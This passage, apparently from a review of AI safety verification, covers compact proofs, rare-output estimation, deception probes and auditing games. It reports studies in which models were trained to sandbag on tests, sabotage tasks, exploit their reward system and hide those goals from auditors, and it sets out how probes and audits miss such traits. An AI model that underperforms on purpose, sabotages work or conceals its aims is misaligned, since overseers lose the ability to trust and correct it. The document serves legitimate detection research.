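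Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. For example, the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention, so a proof can replace a large table of scores with a single scale. But the scale only approximates the scores, so the proof has to assume that whatever the scale leaves out has the worst possible effect. The table gives results for some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, averaged over the 151 networks.

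| Proof strategy | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for variables that the parts share | 34.9% | 2 million |
| With the correction, and with simpler approximations for two parts of the network | 61.0% | 2 million |
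| The same approximations, with a cruder limit on their error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

All these figures describe the same networks, whose true accuracy is above 99.9%. The proven bounds are lower because the proofs leave out some information about the networks. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a variable y. One part is 10 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, while the other is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2. The sum is always 10, but a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only that the sum is at least 0, because it lets y take a different value in each part. The correction in the table moves most of the effect of a shared variable into one part, which doubles the proven accuracy.

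The proofs can also cover sets of inputs too large to check exhaustively. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the three-number strategy gave a proven average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for.

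These bounds are weak evidence of safety, though. If a wrong answer counted as a violation, a proven accuracy of 95.3% would still allow 47 million violations in a billion requests. A tester who ran just over 60 random inputs without an error could claim the same limit with 95% confidence, and networks as good as these would usually pass that test. Unlike the test, the proof needs no confidence level, because it does not depend on which inputs the tester draws. It also certifies particular sequences that nobody has run. But to establish an absence claim, it would have to certify every sequence, and even running every input cannot do that for a network that sometimes makes mistakes.

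### Why small errors add up

A proof about a deeper network would have to combine approximations from many components. Gross and colleagues had trouble doing this even in their one-layer networks. The single scale approximates the full table of attention scores very well, but the table is a product of several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, they had to allow for the possibility that the errors reinforced one another. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof no longer established anything useful.

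Suppose 10,000 terms in a sum are each wrong by 0.01. If the signs of the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by about 1. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and the total is off by 100. To prove a limit much below 100, one has to show why the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of this that a person could understand. The errors may cancel simply because nothing gives them the same sign.

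Later work applied the same method to networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs also gave useful bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. Researchers wrote the proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to handling larger models. It proposes instead to get proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first network's activations as combinations of features shared across several layers.

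### Formal verification in 2026

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a mathematical specification. Gross and colleagues note that most of this work on neural networks concerns local robustness. For example, a verifier might prove that changing the brightness of each pixel in one photograph by up to 1% never alters the network's label for it. This rules out the invisible alterations that fool image classifiers, but only for that photograph. One approach is to calculate the range of values each unit could take and pass those ranges from layer to layer. The ranges tend to become too wide because, as in the proofs about attention, the method combines worst cases that may not be able to occur together.

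Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a yearly contest between tools for verifying neural networks. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The field therefore has standard formats and fair comparisons, but verifying language models is still largely a goal. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the need for methods as urgent and uses automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, to predict what different network designs can and cannot do. Such a result would apply to a design, but the developer needs to know about one set of trained weights.

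AI may remove some of the manual work that limits compact proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in their ability to write formal proofs. A small checking program rejects any incorrect step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But if a network's errors stay small for no reason that can be stated briefly, AI will not find a short proof.

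### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to study what typically happens than to seek worst-case guarantees. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also funded their work. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

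Prime numbers provide a good example. Around one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in 13.8², or one in 191. But a prime of this size is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as an average number. This raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring it to about one in 145. That is close to the frequency mathematicians find by counting, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

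A correct proof stays correct whatever else people learn, but a new argument can move a heuristic estimate in either direction, and can even make it worse for a time. In the example, the true observation about odd numbers moved the estimate further from the right answer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can write down a general procedure that accepts good heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments informally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites Erdős and Ulam's 1971 argument that Fermat's last theorem was probably true, which appeared more than 20 years before the proof.

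These estimates differ from sampling even when they use some checked cases. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates this by estimating the average of a score over all numbers up to 2³⁰. The score is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The heuristic estimate starts from an average of zero and presumes that the scores are unrelated, so it adjusts only for the numbers checked and gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. ARC's researchers want to reason about neural networks in this way, and never to assume that a model, or even one neuron in it, will behave on new inputs as it did on old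 ones.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether information from inside a model helps to estimate the probability of events too rare for plain sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. Each input consisted of tokens drawn at random from a set such as English words or hexadecimal digits, and the rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next.

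To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight types of input. For each model and type of input, they then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

Two of their four methods are forms of importance sampling. They look for inputs that favour the target token and reweight the results, much as Angell and colleagues did with harmful responses. One treats each input position separately, while the other also accounts for the combined effect of several tokens.

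The other two methods extrapolate from activations. For quadratic logit decomposition, Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's final step and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. They assumed the parts were also independent, which let them combine any first part with any second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples would give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target token. Their fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

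The two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than the baseline, which gave every token the same best-fitting constant and was used in place of plain sampling. The form of importance sampling that treats positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the other form was better on the larger ones.

This result favours search over explanation, since importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that work without such inputs. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random. A developer worried about a well-hidden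 trigger would have similar difficulty finding it.

The scores also make the methods look more usable than they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when a method returns zero, and that they therefore adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer estimating an unknown risk would not have. The paper's own method multiplies probabilities over a series of rising score levels, as Eshra and colleagues do for long responses.

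### Beating sampling without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since narrowed its goal to doing at least as well as random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. The principle implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by analysing the networks, without having them play.

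The clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention, with random weights. It estimates a network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell-curve distribution. For a single unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, calculus gives an average output of 0.399 when the inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

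For a whole network, the method carries a description of the distribution from layer to layer:

1. Start with the known averages and variances of the inputs.
2. Use the weights to calculate the averages of the next layer's values, how much each varies and how they vary together.
3. Calculate approximately how the units' nonlinear step changes these figures.
4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the average at the output.

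More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling with the same amount of computation by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer than sampling in practice, because it has not been optimised for real hardware.

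The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Their relative error stayed below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss. ARC and the company AIcrowd now run a contest to improve the method on deeper networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase from 8 layers to 32.

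Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the step from each stage of training to the next still missing. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the present method does not identify which ones to track. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are tiny compared with commercial language models, which have billions of weights. Even so, ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" for a method that works from the weights to match sampling on one with 432 weights. The largest that ARC's researchers more or less completely understand has 32, according to 4o4-ai's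 *AlgZoo*, a summary of the post.

### When the assumptions fail

4o4-ai's *competing with sampling*, another summary of ARC's work, shows how much an independence assumption can reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, it would take about 10¹⁸ trials to see all three together, but about three million samples for each are enough to estimate the joint probability at one in 10¹⁸. If all three instead have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than that estimate. Butler and Finelli's warning about safeguards that fail together applies here too.

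Such connections would be a coincidence in a random network, but training can create them. Wu and colleagues' guarantee of accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and a trained network is not typical of these. The guarantee would be especially unsuited to a model that had learned to deceive its developers. ARC responds with the conjecture that every departure from a good heuristic estimate has a structural explanation, which a better argument could include. The conjecture does not provide a way to find that explanation.

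It may sometimes be impossible to work out how a model works from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a model's weights hid an algorithm in this way, developers could learn no more by examining them than by testing the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore proposes watching the training process and recording each new structure as it forms. Developers would use these records to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimator would have to stay reliable during this training, which could otherwise lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors without removing the danger. ARC's executive director describes the programme in *Returning to ARC* as "an ambitious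 bet".

### What a proof would have to specify

Even a perfect proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. That statement was easy to write for the networks of Gross and colleagues, because the right answer is the largest number in the input. "Causes no harm" has no comparable definition. Whether an answer about a chemical does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the weights contain neither fact. ARC's researcher writes that the programme needs a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and thinks this is the most neglected part of the programme.

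Wu and Hilton suggest a way to make some vague properties precise. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its reply with "YES" when asked whether the code has bugs. A developer could then try to prove that this never happens, or estimate its probability. But the result would be about GPT-4's verdicts, so it would not rule out bugs that GPT-4 overlooks. The analysis would also have to cover GPT-4's weights, which makes the problem of size worse.

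The set of inputs also needs a definition, but no formula describes what people will ask a model. ARC's researcher would learn about the inputs by sampling them and use stricter methods only for the model. The argument is that training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This argument is weaker for inputs from users who are trying to break the model.

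Alternatively, Wu and Hilton suggest using an artificial distribution that gives every possible input some probability. An estimate for that distribution could in principle reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But if every 100-token prompt is equally likely, a trigger consisting of one exact prompt has a probability of about one in 10⁴⁷⁰, and the estimator would have to distinguish that from zero. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of about one in a billion.

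The statements that are easiest to make precise tend to be the least useful. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens in their experiments, and they point out that a developer who feared one token could filter it out. They worry more about behaviour that unfolds over long stretches of text or through actions in the world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

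## Controlled experiments: finding traits planted in models

When investigators examine a real model and find nothing wrong, they cannot tell whether the model is harmless or their methods failed, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore take an ordinary model, train a hidden behaviour or goal into it (a planted trait), and give it to investigators who do not know what the trait is. They then score the investigators' conclusions against the known answer. Researchers call this an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

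Experimenters can measure how much each kind of evidence adds by varying what investigators may use. Some investigators might only chat with the model, while others also read its activations. A fair comparison needs groups that differ in nothing else, and it needs some harmless models, because otherwise an investigator could succeed by calling every model dangerous. Most experiments so far lack either matched groups or harmless models.

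### Sleeper agents

The best-known planted traits come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well when the prompt suggested that the models were still in training, but to misbehave, for example by writing code with security flaws, when it suggested that they were in use. Standard safety training did not remove these traits. The experiment does not show that ordinary training ever produces similar traits, because the researchers planted these.

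In April 2024, Anthropic reported an attempt to detect the same models' harmful behaviour from their activations. The researchers wrote two short texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. It answers yes in one and no in the other. They used the difference between the two texts' activations in a middle layer as the direction for a probe, much as Heidari and colleagues later did in their work on evaluation awareness. Given one prompt that would trigger the harmful behaviour and one that would not, the probe scored the triggering prompt higher 99.3% of the time. This figure is the AUROC, a standard measure on which guessing scores 50%. The researchers applied the probe to activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and built it without using any information about the cue or the kind of harm.

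The method correctly found nothing in the original model, but other checks make the result less impressive. Pairs of texts about simple factual questions, unrelated to danger, worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%. Directions chosen at random did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. This was because, on coding questions, the difference between dangerous and harmless prompts was one of the largest in the models' activations, so many methods would have found it. Anthropic warns that planting the trait may have made the difference so large, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might show no similar difference.

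The probe also has to be run on a dangerous prompt to flag it. Anthropic's researchers knew the cue and included it in their test prompts, but a developer looking for an unknown trait would not know which cue to include. If the cue is missing from 100,000 test prompts, the probe has nothing to detect, and the absence of flags adds little to the clean test results. The probe would be more useful after release, when it could check every request as it came in.

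### What a probe's error rates mean when deception is rare

Anyone who uses a probe on live traffic has to consider how often it raises false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes distinguished honest responses from strategically deceptive ones with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

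Suppose a developer runs such a probe on a million responses, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe catches 95 of the 100 deceptive responses. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, or 9,999. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,094 flagged responses is therefore deceptive. The table shows how this share depends on how common deception is.

| Frequency of deceptive responses | Deceptive responses flagged, per million responses | Honest responses flagged, per million responses | Share of flagged responses that are deceptive |
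|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 | about 10,000 | 0.01% |

A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a response is deceptive by 0.95/0.01, or 95. But if the odds start at one to 9,999, a flag raises them to only about one to 105. Catching 99% of deceptive responses instead of 95% would add just four correct flags to the roughly 10,000 flags. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to lower the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

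A high AUROC does not guarantee such a low rate. A probe can have an AUROC of 0.999 even if one honest response in 1,000 scores higher than every deceptive one. In the example, about 1,000 honest responses would then score higher than all 100 deceptive ones. The probe could still narrow a million responses down to a set small enough for people or a second method to check, which may be very useful to a developer with enough staff.

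The developer can also count flags to judge the model as a whole. An honest model would produce about 100 flags in 10,000 responses, give or take ten or so. A model that deceived in one response in 100 would produce about 194, which would stand out. One that deceived in one response in 10,000 would produce about 101, which would be indistinguishable from an honest model's count. Even detecting the more deceptive model depends on knowing the false-alarm rate for the model and prompts in question, because an honest model would produce about 200 flags if that rate were 2% rather than 1%.

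### A contest over deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners on sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests except under a condition known only to the red team. Their better results under that condition proved that they had the ability. The other three models were benign, though two had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests they underperformed on.

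In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It classified one model out of five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, although one of them computed exactly the same thing as a reference model that the team knew to be benign. It put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25%, although Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have overstated its confidence. Coin tosses would get at most one model right about 19% of the time, so the score does not prove that the blue team's methods were worse than guessing.

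The probes did better than the blue team that used them. They gave Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, raised scores on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts because it had several reasons to distrust the probes. The harmless quirks in two other models set them off. A third model, which was benign, looked suspicious when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The probes did not work on Oak, the other sandbagging model, though the team noticed this in its own checks and ignored their results for that model. The team could not tell beforehand which signals to believe.

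The rules also gave the probes an advantage, because the red team could train its models to evade behavioural methods but not methods that read the activations. A developer that uses probes only for testing, never in training, would have a similar advantage. The contest does not show how well the probes would have worked on a model whose training had made it better at evading them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few worked solutions. After training on a single solution, Cedar's test scores rose sharply, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging to 96%. It also stopped suspecting one of the benign models. But it wrongly judged Oak benign, after correctly identifying it in the first phase, so its final score was two out of five. The team had run out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak was underperforming.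 When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

This kind of training requires access to the weights but no explanation of them, and the investigators still judge the model by its answers. It restored full performance on every test where a model was deliberately underperforming and the researchers tried it. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging because benign models sometimes improved too. The reference model, for example, gained ten points on one set of questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging even if they cannot tell whether it is there.

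After the contest, both teams tried further internal methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt sandbagging and raise its score. At the most favourable noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were underperforming and 4% on tasks where they were not, too small a difference to be a reliable sign. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into features, found some features in the sandbagging models with labels related to errors and hedging. But the strongest feature in the unaltered original model had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing, and a blue team could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues could not agree on how useful sparse autoencoders would have been. They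 also note that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

### Weights or training data

Investigators had done better in an earlier contest, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu present the contest as a success for interpretability, saying that teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But by their account, the losing team differed from the others in both its tools and its access to data, so the contest cannot show which made the difference.

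The distinction matters because training data is evidence of how a model came to be as it is, rather than of its behaviour or internal workings. Training data may be unusually revealing when researchers have planted a trait. Marks and colleagues used documents that described the behaviour, so an investigator who found those documents would have practically found the answer. If a trait arose by itself, the training data might contain no such documents.

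Anthropic later repeated the contest with an AI agent in place of the human teams, so the same investigation could be run many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. This is better evidence than the human contest that examining the model's internals helped. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, and an agent that loses track of a long investigation may need different help from a person.

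Two other agents in the same project worked from behaviour alone. One looked for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations, and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to go through the many transcripts it produced. The other built tests for a behaviour the researchers had named, which distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A developer making an absence claim also names the kind of harm it excludes, so the second task is closer to what the developer needs. But the failures were mostly in subtle or rare behaviours, which are also the most likely to be missed in ordinary testing.

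### When behavioural tools beat internal ones

AuditBench provides the broadest comparison so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented references and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it, which made 56 models in all. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. Another model counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right.

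With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools, all behavioural, raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a helper model wrote a wide variety of prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the inputs for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The internal tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which pushed a model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

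In some cases, the agent used internal tools to find behaviours it had missed with chat alone. For one model that argued against specific laws on AI, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe activations in words. With each of two behavioural tools, it succeeded in 15. None of the internal tools helped the agent find another behaviour, which was giving only praise to researchers from one company. With a behavioural tool, it found this in 15 attempts on one version of the model and 14 on another.

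The agent sometimes misunderstood the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore measure the agent's skill as well as the value of the tools, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same weakness with behavioural evidence, where the agent misread transcript summaries that plainly described a planted behaviour.

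How far the behavioural tools led depended on how the researchers had planted the traits. The best of these tools makes a model continue plain text, and it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Its advantage was much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations, and almost disappeared on those that had also received the stronger training against confession. On that hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a tool would lead an investigator to flag a harmless model.

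Behavioural audits seem to work best when a model's written reasoning reveals the planted trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment in which an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models. The researchers measured how often each model openly used the bias in its written reasoning when it gave the biased answer. The more often a model did so, the more often the agent found the bias without tools for inspecting the model's internal workings (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 is perfect).

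Anthropic's behavioural testing clearly succeeded on models that did not try to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would notice a model that was sabotaging its work. They trained three saboteurs and two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to judge the models. He identified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure of each saboteur.

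The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three. It almost always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its overall report. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. One saboteur had written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. Taylor and colleagues' blue team also read transcripts and tried prompts, but it failed against a model built to leave no such traces. Treutlein and colleagues accept that their result covers only overt sabotage, and that a model that recognised the audit might have behaved well throughout.

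### From planted traits to traits that arise by themselves

A planted trait may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a trait with brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others (2025) showing that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's activations. In that work, an agent that compared activations before and after the training identified the subject of the training much better than one that relied on prompts. A trait that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely, and a developer may have no earlier version without the trait for comparison.

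A planted trait may also be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models to underperform without having to think about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to work out when to do so and how to avoid notice, and it could reveal the plan in its written reasoning. Probes might also respond more strongly to a model that represented itself as deceiving someone. But such a model might also adapt to attempts to expose it, so the success rate for finding planted traits is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

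Failures in these contests can support firmer conclusions than successes. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and cleared one that was sandbagging. This shows that a model can be hiding underperformance even after a competent team has looked for it with those methods and found none. A success shows that a method can find one kind of trait, planted in one way, in one kind of model.

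Bertolino and Strigini wanted a record of how often each method of excluding faults had missed one, and auditing games are starting to build such a record for language models. If a method eventually found 95% of planted traits, that figure would describe models that researchers had altered. To apply it to a new model, the developer would have to assume that a natural trait was about as easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results already vary widely with how researchers trained the altered models, and that nobody knows whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that nobody planted. After the sleeper-agent experiment, Anthropic proposed looking for training conditions in which deceptive models emerge by themselves, and creating such models safely in the laboratory. Researchers would not know in advance which of these models were deceptive, so they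 would need another way to confirm it before they could score a detection method.

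## Controlled experiments: testing the explanations themselves

An investigator can win an auditing game by finding the planted trait while being mistaken about how the weights produce it, so researchers need other tests to find out whether a mechanistic account is true. For an ordinary trained model, they have no known correct account to compare it with. They therefore change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the account predicts.

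### Changing a model from the inside

A common test case is indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Suppose a researcher thinks one component of the network detects which name appears twice.

The simplest test is ablation, which removes the component's contribution. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this: replacing the component's activations with zeros, with their averages over many prompts, or with those from another prompt (resampling). If the component does what the researcher thinks, the model should assign a lower probability to "Mary".

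Activation patching moves information from one prompt to another. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break it down into three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. In the example, "Anna gave a drink to" could replace "John gave a drink to", so that no name appears twice.
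3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, but swap in one component's activation from the other.

Researchers can test whether a component is necessary for the answer by putting its activation from the altered prompt into the original run, and whether it is sufficient to restore the answer by putting its original activation into the altered run.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations, as Heidari and colleagues did with their "evaluation" direction. Steering shows that a direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

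For a whole circuit, researchers measure faithfulness, or how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers by itself. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it from m, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one:

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt).

Here m_clean comes from the original prompt, m_corrupt from the altered one, and m_patched from the altered prompt after the researchers restore the circuit's original signals. If these values are 4, −1 and 3.25, the faithfulness is 4.25/5, or 0.85. The researchers kept the smallest circuit they found that reached an average of 0.85, so their accounts can leave out up to 15% of the effect. A model can lose part of the effect and still give the right answer by a smaller margin, so this 15% is not the share of prompts on which the accounts fail.

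To test an account's completeness, or whether it leaves anything out, researchers can disable the circuit it describes and see whether the rest of the network still does the task. Earlier researchers found that the circuit for indirect object identification has backup components that take over when the main ones are disabled. An account that omitted the backups could be highly faithful but still incomplete. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks did well on both kinds of test, but according to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict versions of both.

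### Effects that do not confirm the account

An intervention can change a model's answer for a different reason than the researcher assumes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. By the usual standards, they looked like part of the model's knowledge of capitals.

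Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same activations whatever the question, so they could not be carrying information specific to Paris. They seem to supply a steady signal that the rest of the network relies on, and zeroing them removed it. Comparing them with random neurons could not have revealed this.

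A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. One led from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Yavuz ran Qwen3-1.7B on this question but replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, which asked who the main character was. The model then answered "Simba". Its answer began with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 such questions, and two other small models gave similar results. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

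Copying in the 12 neurons' values from an unrelated question also removed most of the margin for the right answer, typically 85% to 92% of it, though these estimates are very uncertain. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, so the effect does not by itself show that the neurons carry the intermediate step. Yavuz does not claim that they represent only the intermediate name.

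Patching can also activate a "dormant pathway", a route through the network that is inactive in normal use. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the model does not normally produce it that way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this. Makelov and others warned in 2023 that explanations found by such interventions can misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of one of the methods replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good reply for a developer who wants to control a model by patching it, but it does not help one who wants to know what the model will do after release, when nobody is patching it.

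Faithfulness scores have a related weakness. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the signals that reach it from the rest of the network, often with inputs it would not normally receive. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that standard automated methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

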